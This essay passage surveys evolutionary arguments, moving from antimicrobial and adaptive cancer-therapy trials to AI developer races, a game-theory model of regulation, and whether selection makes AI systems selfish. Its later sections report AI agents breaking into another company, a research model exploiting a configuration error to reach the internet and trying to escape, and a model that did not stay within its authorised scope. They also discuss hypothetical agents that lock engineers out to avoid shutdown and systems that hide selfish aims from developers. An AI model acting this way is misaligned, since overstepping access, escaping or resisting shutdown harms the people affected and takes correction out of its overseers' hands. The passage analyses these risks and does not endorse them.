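Huijben, Bell and colleagues (2013), in *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, used mice with rodent malaria to test the argument for moderate doses. In one experiment, they infected each mouse with about ten resistant parasites and a million sensitive ones. In another, they imitated a new mutation by adding about 25 resistant parasites to an infection that already contained roughly a billion sensitive ones.

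They began treatment on the sixth day. Some mice received 8 milligrams of the drug pyrimethamine per kilogram daily for five or seven days. Others received a single dose of 8 or 4 milligrams per kilogram, and some received no drug. Each group started with eight mice in one experiment and ten in the other, and the analysis included five to ten per group.

Resistant parasites barely grew in the untreated mice, and their numbers rose with the amount of drug. Huijben and colleagues estimated that resistant parasites were 162 times as likely to infect a mosquito after aggressive treatment as after light treatment. They calculated this from the density of the parasite's transmissible form, without feeding mosquitoes on the mice. The untreated mice became the sickest, but the aggressively treated mice were no healthier than those given a single dose.

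This is good evidence that competitive release happens and can be large. It doesn't test the main argument for high doses, that they are better at preventing resistance mutations, because the researchers supplied the resistant parasites themselves. Huijben and colleagues acknowledged that they could not make clinical recommendations from one animal model and one drug.

### Adaptive therapy for prostate cancer

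Cancer doctors face a similar choice, between destroying as much of a tumour as possible and keeping it under control. In adaptive therapy, they adjust treatment to the tumour's response, often by stopping the drug once the tumour shrinks and restarting it when it grows back. Resistant cells are often at a disadvantage when the drug is absent, for example because they use energy to pump it out, so sensitive cells should outgrow them during the pauses. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017) showed mathematically in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* that containing a tumour or infection can sometimes more than double the time before treatment fails, even if resistant cells have no such disadvantage.

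Researchers at the Moffitt Cancer Center tried adaptive therapy on men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to treatments that lower testosterone. The men took abiraterone, a drug that blocks the remaining production of testosterone. The researchers tracked each man's cancer by measuring PSA, a protein in the blood that rises and falls roughly with the number of cancer cells. They stopped the drug when a man's PSA had fallen by more than half and restarted it when his PSA returned to its original level.

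*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 men in the trial with 16 who met its entry requirements but chose continuous treatment.

| Result | Adaptive (17 men) | Continuous (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
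| Average share of time off the drug | 46% | – |

Four of the men on adaptive therapy were still cycling on and off the drug without progression after 53 to 70 months.

Zhang and colleagues used the men's PSA records to estimate how strongly sensitive cells suppress resistant ones. In their model, the growth rate of resistant cells is proportional to

1 − (R + αS) / K

where R and S are the numbers of resistant and sensitive cells, K is the largest number of cells the tumour can support, and α measures the suppression. When resistant cells are rare, their number falls only if S is greater than K/α. With an α of 2, which the researchers had assumed before the trial, sensitive cells must fill more than half of the available space. With their later estimate of 6, a sixth is enough. With an α of 0.8, sensitive cells can never make the resistant ones decline, and adaptive therapy failed in the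 simulation.

If the estimate of 6 for α is right, many of the men received too much of the drug, because delays in stopping it left too few sensitive cells. But the researchers fitted α to the records of the same men whose results it is supposed to explain, and they assumed it was the same for all of them.

The weakest part of the trial is its comparison group. *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017), an interim report on the first 11 men, compared them with 546 men in an earlier trial. All 11 had already responded well to abiraterone, but the 546 had not yet taken it when they enrolled. The report also lacked blood measurements that help to predict how well men do on the drug, so the two groups might have differed from the start. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer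 evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticised the report for both problems and argued that patients should stay on continuous treatment until someone ran a proper randomised trial.

Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues conceded in *Response to Mistry* (2021) that their controls were "imperfect". They showed that the 16 men in the control group had similar PSA levels and tumour grades to the men on adaptive therapy, but one of the blood measurements Mistry had asked for was not routine in the control group. They had planned a randomised trial, but doctors had begun to prescribe abiraterone earlier in the disease.

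The 19-month difference is large, and the two groups look similar on the available measures. But the men chose their own treatment, and there were only 33 of them, so a few who were healthier to begin with could account for part of the difference. The estimated reduction in the death rate was 59% (95% confidence interval, 17% to 80%).

Stopping and restarting treatment doesn't help by itself. According to the review *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer*, earlier trials of intermittent hormone therapy on a fixed schedule found little or no difference from continuous treatment. Zhang and colleagues attribute one such result to the initial eight months of treatment, which had nearly eliminated the sensitive cells. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the trial ended.

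### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent laboratory work suggests that adaptive therapy suits only some cancers. In *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer*, Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive therapy made the drug carboplatin more effective without a higher daily dose. They attributed the benefit to the lower fitness of the resistant cells.

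Researchers from the Moffitt group then obtained the opposite result with lung cancer. In *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, Pressley, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) tested the drug alectinib in mice with human lung tumours, with five mice in each group. Untreated mice survived an average of 52 days, mice on adaptive therapy 127, and mice on continuous treatment 221.

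Pressley and colleagues had expected adaptive therapy to work better. When they looked for an explanation, they found little evidence that crowding slowed the tumours. In four of the five untreated mice, an exponential model fit the tumour's growth better than one in which growth slows as space runs out. The tumours grew by about 7.6% a day and doubled in about nine days. If cells barely compete, sparing the sensitive ones does little to restrain the resistant ones and leaves the mouse with a larger tumour. Five mice per group is a small sample, but the result is what the theory predicts when competition is weak.

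The randomised ANZadapt trial compares adaptive with continuous use of abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide, in men with advanced prostate cancer. ANZUP, a cancer trials group in Australia and New Zealand, lists the trial as being in follow-up. The registry entry *Comparing treatment strategies for advanced prostate cancer* gives an estimated enrolment of 168 men at 19 sites. Random assignment answers Mistry's main objection, because it leaves only chance differences between the groups.

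Another trial tested whether men whose prostate cancer still responded to hormone treatment could stop taking it. CancerNetwork's *ADT/ARPI Suspension Displays Feasibility in Responders With Metastatic HSPC* (2026) reports that 45 of 78 men who had responded well remained off treatment for 18 months. This suggests that some patients can pause treatment for a long time, but not that competition between cells kept their cancer under control.

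### Why researchers could test this dispute

Evolutionary arguments can support opposed advice in medicine as well as in social analogies. The premise that drugs select for resistance can support either a higher or a lower dose, and choosing between them requires facts about mutation, competition and toxicity. Researchers have been able to look for those facts, and in a little over a decade they moved from a general argument to separate predictions for different diseases.

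It helped that both sides wanted to know how many resistant microbes or cells a treatment leaves behind. Day and Read could compare the two models once they noticed that Ankomah and Levin had used a different threshold. Researchers can also measure the relative fitness of two strains by counting them before and after treatment. In patients, they often have to rely on a less precise, indirect measure such as PSA.

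They can also repeat the test. Huijben, Boampong and colleagues (2026) write in *Lessons from oncology* that resistance to a cancer drug evolves separately in each patient, so every patient is a new trial, but resistant bacteria and insects spread from one hospital or farm to another. The paper describes a study of seven intensive care units in five European countries, which found no difference in resistance between rotating antibiotics over time and giving different ones to different patients. Such studies are rare because they are expensive and need many similar places that don't affect each other. So even when selection is literal, a dispute can be hard to settle if the population is too large to replicate.

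Cancer researchers also largely share a goal, since a treatment that delays resistance usually helps the patient who takes it. With infections, the patient's interest may conflict with everyone else's. Read and colleagues note that withholding treatment would usually be the best way to prevent resistance. If a high dose cured one patient a day sooner but made resistant infections slightly more common in the city, two doctors could agree on both effects and still prescribe different doses.

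Disputes about society usually lack at least one of these advantages. Disputes about firms come closest to having them all, because there are many firms and official records show when they grow or close. But advisers may still disagree about whether to count firms, their routines or their regions. Bernhardi and Spencer had no shared goal, and they argued about nations, which are few and affect each other. Nobody could test how the nineteenth century would have gone with fewer wars.

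A government responsible for thirty similar fishing bays would be better able to test a fine for overfishing. It could impose the fine in fifteen bays chosen at random and compare fish stocks in the two groups after five years. The comparison would show whether the fine works, as long as the crews that overfish don't move to the other bays.

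## Evolutionary arguments about AI developers

No government could run the fishing experiment on the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, because there are only a few such companies and they watch each other closely. People still confidently predict which kind of developer will do best under competition, and they disagree about whether to slow AI development or speed it up.

Some say careless AI developers will beat careful ones, so governments should regulate AI developers or the developers should agree to slow down. Others say buyers and courts punish unsafe products, so competition can make AI safer. A third group warns that if their country holds back, rival states will win. Effective accelerationists want faster development everywhere because they think evolution favours growth.

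### Pressure to cut corners

Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher, published the best-known version of the argument about careless developers in 2023. Boudry and Friederich quote his prediction that companies and governments will adopt the most effective AI agents they can in order to beat their rivals. He expected them to let these agents make more and more decisions with less oversight. He wanted both technical safeguards and institutions that would help developers cooperate.

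As evidence that competition makes developers careless, Hendrycks points out that they have moved from programs with explicit rules, which a person could read, to deep learning systems, which learn from data and often surprise their makers. This change did make AI systems harder to understand, but it is weak evidence for his claim. Deep learning worked much better, so a company with no rivals would probably have adopted it too.

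Hendrycks explicitly relies on natural selection, but he applies Lewontin's conditions to AI systems. His claim about companies needs much less theory. If a company can release a model three months sooner by skipping tests, and customers want the newest model, its rivals have a reason to skip tests too. This would hold in a race between just two companies, even if neither ever failed or produced a spin-off.

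### Customers who punish accidents

Boudry and Friederich answer that some dangerous technologies have become safer in competitive industries. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate every accident, because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although early critics predicted that competing companies would rush to build cheap reactors and let safety standards slip.

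This argument is also explicitly evolutionary, though Boudry and Friederich don't consider markets a very good example of natural selection. Products vary, new ones descend from old ones, and customers decide which survive.

They give regulation and liability laws part of the credit, so their examples don't show that pressure from customers alone would have made flying safe. An opponent of AI regulation could still cite the airlines' fear of losing passengers, and a supporter could cite the inspectors who ground unsafe planes. A researcher could try to separate the two causes by comparing accident rates before and after a country tightened its rules.

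Boudry and Friederich also describe two differences that could make AI harder to regulate than nuclear power. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways. Engineers also understand reactors much better than deep learning systems.

Liability has a limit too, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer can save $50 million by skipping some tests, but this creates a 1% chance of an accident that does $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so the tests are worth their cost. But if the developer has only $3 billion, its expected loss is at most $30 million, so skipping the tests is profitable.

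Customers discipline a company only if they notice what it does. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between AI companies and their users, and treats trust as a decision to check less often. In the model, companies can shift more and more risk onto users who trust them completely. Even vigilant customers may not object when the harm falls on someone else, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

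*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a more hopeful reason for caution. Many of the most severe risks from an AI system may fall first on its developers and immediate users, whereas nuclear powers are less exposed to accidents with their own weapons. If so, developers have a selfish reason to be careful, at least about the risks they recognise.

### Rival states

American officials have mostly argued from competition between countries. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". That July, the Trump administration called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026, while leading developers were calling for a slower pace, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

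These statements describe a race and don't mention natural selection. Like the argument for rescuing the shipyard, they rest on ordinary claims about what a rival could do with its lead. They also depend on the premise that slowing down would mean losing the race.

Someone who accepts that the race matters can still recommend policies other than acceleration. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that democracies must outpace autocracies but also be careful, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*. He supported controls on computer chip exports to China. If the controls slow China down, the United States can be more careful without losing its lead.

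ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without American models and methods to learn from. The article compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. If American developers delayed their releases by six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting the computing power that American companies use would probably reduce their lead but not eliminate it.

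These estimates depend on how much Chinese developers gain by following American ones, which outsiders can only infer. But even on pessimistic assumptions, American developers would probably keep their lead through a short pause. If they all stopped for six weeks while Chinese developers continued at full speed, a lead of six and a half months would shrink to about five. On the same assumptions, a year-long pause would eliminate the lead.

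### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, used the pseudonym Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), he and a co-author argued that the laws of physics favour systems that get better at capturing and using energy. They saw life, intelligence and capitalism as products of this tendency. They recommended following it by speeding up technology, and said they had no particular allegiance to biological life.

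This is the most openly evolutionary of the arguments for acceleration, but it's unclear what population it applies to. Companies and countries compete with each other, but human civilisation has no known competitors. Selection cannot favour fast-growing civilisations over cautious ones if only one exists.

Even with many civilisations, the fastest-growing might not last. Suppose one kind of civilisation grows by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of destroying itself each year, while another grows by 5% and has a 0.1% chance. After a century, about 37% of the first kind would survive and 90% of the second. But the survivors of the first kind would be much bigger, so which kind evolution favours depends on whether we count civilisations or their total size.

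The argument also has the same gap between facts and values as Spencer's. Nobody needs to campaign for growth if it is inevitable, and people need some other reason to want it if it isn't.

Accelerationists can give another reason, which doesn't depend on evolution. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. This argument is serious, and weighing it would mean comparing the lives that faster development might save with those it might endanger.

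The table gives each argument's answers to the five questions in a simplified form.

| Question | Careless developers win | Customers punish accidents | Rival states win | Evolution favours growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the unit? | Companies and their AI systems | Products and the companies that sell them | States | Civilisation |
| What does the environment reward? | Speed and low costs | A good safety record | Military and economic power | Capturing and using energy |
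| How fast is selection? | Faster than governments can react | Fast enough for accidents to change behaviour | A lead of months may be decisive | Seldom stated |
| Where does it lead? | To less human control | To safer products | To the dominance of the leading state | To more intelligence, human or not |
| Is that good? | No | Yes | Only if our side leads | Yes |
| Explicitly evolutionary? | Yes, about AI systems | Yes, loosely | No | Yes |
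| Advice | Regulate or coordinate | Keep customers informed and companies liable | Accelerate | Accelerate |

### Why replacement may matter little

Companies that develop leading AI models rarely go out of business, so selection among them works mostly through changes in market share, which can be slow. If a careless developer's revenue grew 20% faster each year than a careful one's, the careless developer would take about 24 years to go from a tenth of their combined revenue to nine-tenths.

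Developers can change their policies much faster. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. This was directed change, since no company had to fail first. The companies could reverse their position just as quickly.

There are so few AI companies that chance also affects which ones survive, as it did for the shipyards hit by the flood. Telling selection from bad luck requires many failures, and too few AI companies have failed so far.

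Developers also look ahead. A company may test its models more thoroughly because it expects a new law, or less thoroughly because it has heard that a rival will release a model next month. Governments usually move more slowly than companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the mismatch between AI and political institutions to the hobbits' meeting with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

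### A model of an AI race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used evolutionary game theory to study when regulation would help in a race between AI developers. In their basic model, two developers compete to complete a fixed number of rounds of work. The first to finish wins a large prize, such as dominance of a field of AI, and they share it if they tie. Both also earn some income in every round.

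A developer that works safely pays a small cost in each round. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and works faster, but it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. An inspector may also catch it in any round, in which case it loses that round's income. Han and colleagues compared three strategies:

- Always work safely.
- Always work unsafely.
- Play tit for tat, starting with safe work.

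The model has 100 simulated developers, each using one of these strategies. From time to time, a developer compares its average payoff per round with another's, and is more likely to copy the other's strategy if that payoff is higher. With the main settings, a developer has a 73% chance of copying another whose average payoff is 10 higher. Selection in this model therefore works through imitation, and developers never go bankrupt.

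Suppose the prize is worth 10,000, safe developers need 100 rounds to reach it, and unsafe ones work 1.5 times as fast. The prize is so valuable that we can ignore the safety cost and the income from each round. Each developer's average payoff per round is then as follows.

| Risk of disaster | Two safe developers | Two unsafe developers | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
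| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

When the risk is 20%, developers imitate unsafe behaviour and are better off for it, so a rule that forced them to work safely would lower their payoffs. At 60%, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the fishing bay, and unsafe behaviour spreads although everyone would prefer a safe industry. Regulation helps in this case. At 90%, safe developers in an evenly mixed population earn an average payoff of 25 and unsafe ones about 11, so safe behaviour spreads without any rules.

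The boundaries between these cases follow from the same payoffs. If s is the unsafe developer's speed and p the risk of disaster, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when

p > 1 − 1/s

Imitation favours safe behaviour when safe developers do better in an evenly mixed population, which requires

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range below 33% the innovation zone, between 33% and 78% the dilemma zone, and above 78% the compliance zone.

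An agreement to work safely would be easier to maintain in the part of the dilemma zone where the risk is above about 67%. There, a single unsafe developer among safe ones earns less than 50, so nobody gains by breaking the agreement once everyone has joined. At lower risks, a developer gains by cheating unless there is a penalty.

Tit for tat helps much less in a short race than it did in the fishing bay, because an unsafe developer takes the lead in the first round and its rival can't catch up by becoming unsafe afterwards.

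More competitors make the problem worse. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 19% with two developers and 47% with six. Han and colleagues found that as the number of developers rises, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears.

### When less monitoring helps

The advice can reverse if the prize is far away, because developers then care mainly about their income in each round. With the model's standard values, two developers share an income of 4 per round, and working safely costs 1. If the risk of disaster is 10% and inspectors catch unsafe work 60% of the time, two safe developers each earn 1 per round, and two unsafe ones each average about 1.15. But when a safe developer competes with an unsafe one, the safe one averages about 2.04 and the unsafe one about 0.86, because the safe one gets all the income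 whenever inspectors catch its rival.

Safe behaviour therefore spreads even though developers would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases a regulator should monitor less and encourage risk-taking. So the same model can support opposed policies, depending on how close the prize is and how likely disaster is.

The answer also depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues count the developers' average payoffs per round. In the short race, two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones and gain only by reaching it sooner. For someone who values the prize but doesn't mind waiting, almost any risk of disaster makes safe development better, and the innovation zone nearly vanishes. Han and colleagues checked that their results for the short race still hold if a disaster also harms other racers, but they count only the racers' payoffs. At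 a risk of 20%, two unsafe developers together gain 20 more per round than two safe ones, so society would be worse off if the danger harmed everyone else by more than that.

The model doesn't estimate the actual risk or gain in speed. Han and colleagues built it because there was little data on AI races, and its main use is to show which facts a regulator would need. Real developers also differ from the simulated ones because they know who their few rivals are and can negotiate with them.

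Several later papers extend the model. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) applies it to networks in which developers can have different numbers of rivals. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reviews this research and warns that punishing all risk-taking can suppress beneficial innovation.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes an alternative in which developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to work safely, and only those who sign and then break it are punished. In the model, this leads to good outcomes in every version of the short race. Developers who face a dilemma can bind themselves, and those who would benefit from taking risks don't have to sign. But because developers decide for themselves, this approach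 could go wrong if a disaster would mainly hurt outsiders.

### Restraint in 2026

If competition eliminates restraint, careful developers should either lose ground or become less careful. Anthropic became less careful in one respect in February 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That fits Hendrycks's account of competitive pressure, although Anthropic adapted rather than being replaced.

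In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies feel this pressure, but it doesn't show how much a company would lose by resisting it.

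OpenAI soon slowed down on its own. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold. Stricter security caused significant costs and delays, and new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

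In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after fixing flaws that its own agents had found while trying to escape. In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

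Anthropic then delayed a major training run, although no incident had prompted it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic was moving engineers from capabilities work to safety and security. It continued some smaller research, which would make up for part of the delay.

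Amodei also asked for laws to slow the whole industry. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) describes his proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei assumes without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

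In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on how they would control their models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

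### What these events can test

Under the simplest version of the claim that careless developers win, there would be few such pauses, and companies that paused would lose customers or investors. Hendrycks's argument is more flexible because it allows developers to restrain themselves if they coordinate, so it can explain both Anthropic's decision in February and the later calls for regulation. OpenAI gave a similar reason for wanting common rules. According to the Chinese version of UA.News's article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI was concerned that more cautious companies would otherwise lose to rivals who ignored the risks.

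Boudry and Friederich's comparison with aviation implies that companies become more careful after public failures, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI may have acted because its engineers were alarmed, it feared new laws, or it worried about losing customers. Only the last reason would show customers punishing unsafe products.

Anthropic's share price is ambiguous evidence on whether investors punish restraint. UA.News reports that the shares rose by 16% on the day Anthropic announced its delay. On the same day, however, a broker recommended the shares and Anthropic joined a major stock index, which may also explain the rise.

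Restraint may also have been less of a sacrifice than it looked, because each new generation of models costs more than the last and the leading companies could save money if they all slowed down. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an established company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. If Sacks is right, calling for regulation gives a company a competitive advantage, so such calls are weak evidence about whether real caution can survive. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down, but his company sells AI chips and would lose orders if developers trained fewer models.

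The argument about rival states predicts that Chinese developers would gain on American ones during pauses. But the pauses lasted two weeks, 11 days and six weeks, which is too short to test this because estimates of the gap are accurate only to within about a month. Effective accelerationism predicts that attempts to slow growth will fail in the long run, and one year is too short to test that.

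It is also hard to treat these events as separate cases because the companies reacted to one another. Amodei's essay in September led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to endorse a slower pace almost immediately, so two companies changing their positions is not twice as much evidence as one. We can't observe what Anthropic would have done in November if OpenAI hadn't already paused.

A missed deadline under the accord would be more informative. If one company failed to hire an auditor and gained customers by releasing its models sooner, and the other signatories then dismissed their auditors, that would support the claim that competition erodes safety. If the company instead lost contracts because buyers wanted audited models, that would support the comparison with aviation. Researchers would still need to check whether the company's models had become better or worse for other reasons.

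## Whether selection will make AI systems selfish

AI companies rarely fail, but AI systems are replaced quickly. Developers copy, alter and withdraw them, and users choose among many versions. So the systems might evolve even if the companies hardly do. Boudry and Friederich quote an early version of this idea from the English novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would come to rule the world and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people.

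### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish. His argument has four premises:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition will weaken human control over which systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. The mechanisms that make animals and people altruistic will not protect humans from AI systems.

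AI systems fairly clearly meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They vary because companies and users adapt them to different jobs. A new model usually inherits data, code and training methods from older ones, even if its developer trains it from scratch. People copy some systems far more than others. Hendrycks points out that none of this requires a system to reproduce by itself.

He expects companies to give up oversight gradually. Managers would check an AI system's work carefully at first, check it less often after months without a mistake, and eventually give it vague goals and access to bank accounts.

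To show why selection would favour selfish traits, he imagines that some companies tell their agents never to break the law and others tell them not to get caught breaking it. The less constrained agents have more options, so he expects them to do better in general, even if they seldom break the law. He also expects selection to favour systems that are hard to switch off. If a company can easily remove one system but relies on another for its daily work, the second is more likely to survive.

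Both examples leave something out. Customers may prefer an agent that never breaks the law because they can trust it. And a system that is hard to remove doesn't necessarily spread. Many companies keep old payroll software because replacing it is too much trouble, but hardly anyone still installs it.

Biologists explain much altruism by kinship and reciprocity. Hendrycks thinks these mechanisms are unlikely to make AI systems treat humans well, and may backfire. Reciprocity protects people only while they have something to offer, and he expects AI systems eventually to manage without human help. Selection for helping relatives could lead AI systems to help each other instead of people. But as long as people decide which AI systems to copy, they have something very valuable to offer them.

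Some people expect a similar outcome and welcome it. Hendrycks quotes the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who accepts that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" because he sees them as part of a grander scheme leading the universe towards greater complexity. Hendrycks thinks this confuses evolution with progress. He adds that even by such cosmic standards, slowing down would mean losing at most a few colonised galaxies a year, while a hasty mistake could mean losing everything.

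### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effects. A lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner and leave more cubs of his own. Hendrycks calls this selfish, whatever the lion intends. In the same sense, he says, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word even to AI systems that help people build more intelligent systems, if the new systems are harder to understand.

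By this definition, power looms were selfish too, because they put weavers out of work and factories bought more of them. The definition is legitimate, but it makes the conclusion less alarming than it sounds. Hendrycks also says that selfish AI systems would have no motivation to cooperate with humans, which is a claim about motives. An AI system could put accountants out of work and still do everything its users ask. To reach the more alarming conclusion, he has to show that systems that spread at some people's expense will also come to resist human control.

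In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) denies that language models have selfish motives. An organism dies unless it keeps finding food and repairing itself, so natural selection has given it a drive to do these things. A language model produces text for other people, and its goals come from their prompts.

Ramsey and Tao argue that selfishness is not the source of the danger. For example, a hospital might tell an AI agent to keep its patient records available at all times. If engineers then tried to shut down a faulty server, the agent might lock them out. Patients could die even though the agent made no copies of itself and had no interest in its own survival.

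Many researchers expect a wide range of goals to lead to this kind of behaviour, because a switched-off system can't finish its task. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Heylighen rejects the argument because he thinks no computer could work out the best way to serve a single goal in a world with so many possibilities. But the hospital's agent didn't need the best plan to do harm. If Ramsey and Tao are right, developers who want safe AI systems have to limit what the systems can do in pursuit of a badly chosen goal, as well as discard the selfish ones.

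### Domesticated systems

In a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. A dog that attacks people will often leave no puppies, because its owner has it put down or stops it from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped their control. Some populations fall in between, such as house cats, most of which choose their own mates.

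In an appendix, Hendrycks explains that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. They say that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that AI systems undergo it, but then draws conclusions that apply only to blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors. This criticism seems right. Hendrycks can answer it only by showing that competition will prevent people from choosing which systems survive.

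AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors, but companies still decide which models to train and release. Their control over selection doesn't make the models safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might select the AI systems that are best at killing. Boudry and Friederich would still call those systems domesticated.

An intelligent system might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation is close to circular, since the system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide its aims. They add that for the process to be Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and selecting against the change.

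The charge of circularity is too strong, because a theory of selection doesn't have to explain how a trait first arose. A selfish tendency might appear by accident in training and then spread because developers didn't catch it often enough. Suppose people copy misbehaving variants 10% more often than others, unless the developer catches and deletes them first. These variants become less common if the developer catches more than about 9% of them in each generation (1 − 1/1.1). If their advantage is 50%, the developer has to catch more than a third.

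### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 the debate moved to PNAS, an American scientific journal. In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry warned about evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules or deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution.

They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people choose the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. This distinction is nearly the same as the one between domesticated and feral systems. In ecosystem scenarios, they expect even very simple systems to evolve cheating, parasitism and deception.

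Tierra, a simulation that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, provides good evidence for this. Small programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites soon evolved. They were too short to copy themselves, so they used their neighbours' copying instructions. Nobody had designed them, and they had no intelligence. But Tierra ran in a closed environment, and its programs did no useful work for anyone.

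Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees that blind selection is dangerous but denies that current AI development is close to it. One disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that keeps an archive of programs for writing code. It picks one, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, so the programs are still domesticated. He is right that people are in control, but people who choose a test don't always get the trait they wanted, as the simulated market that charged for tokens showed.

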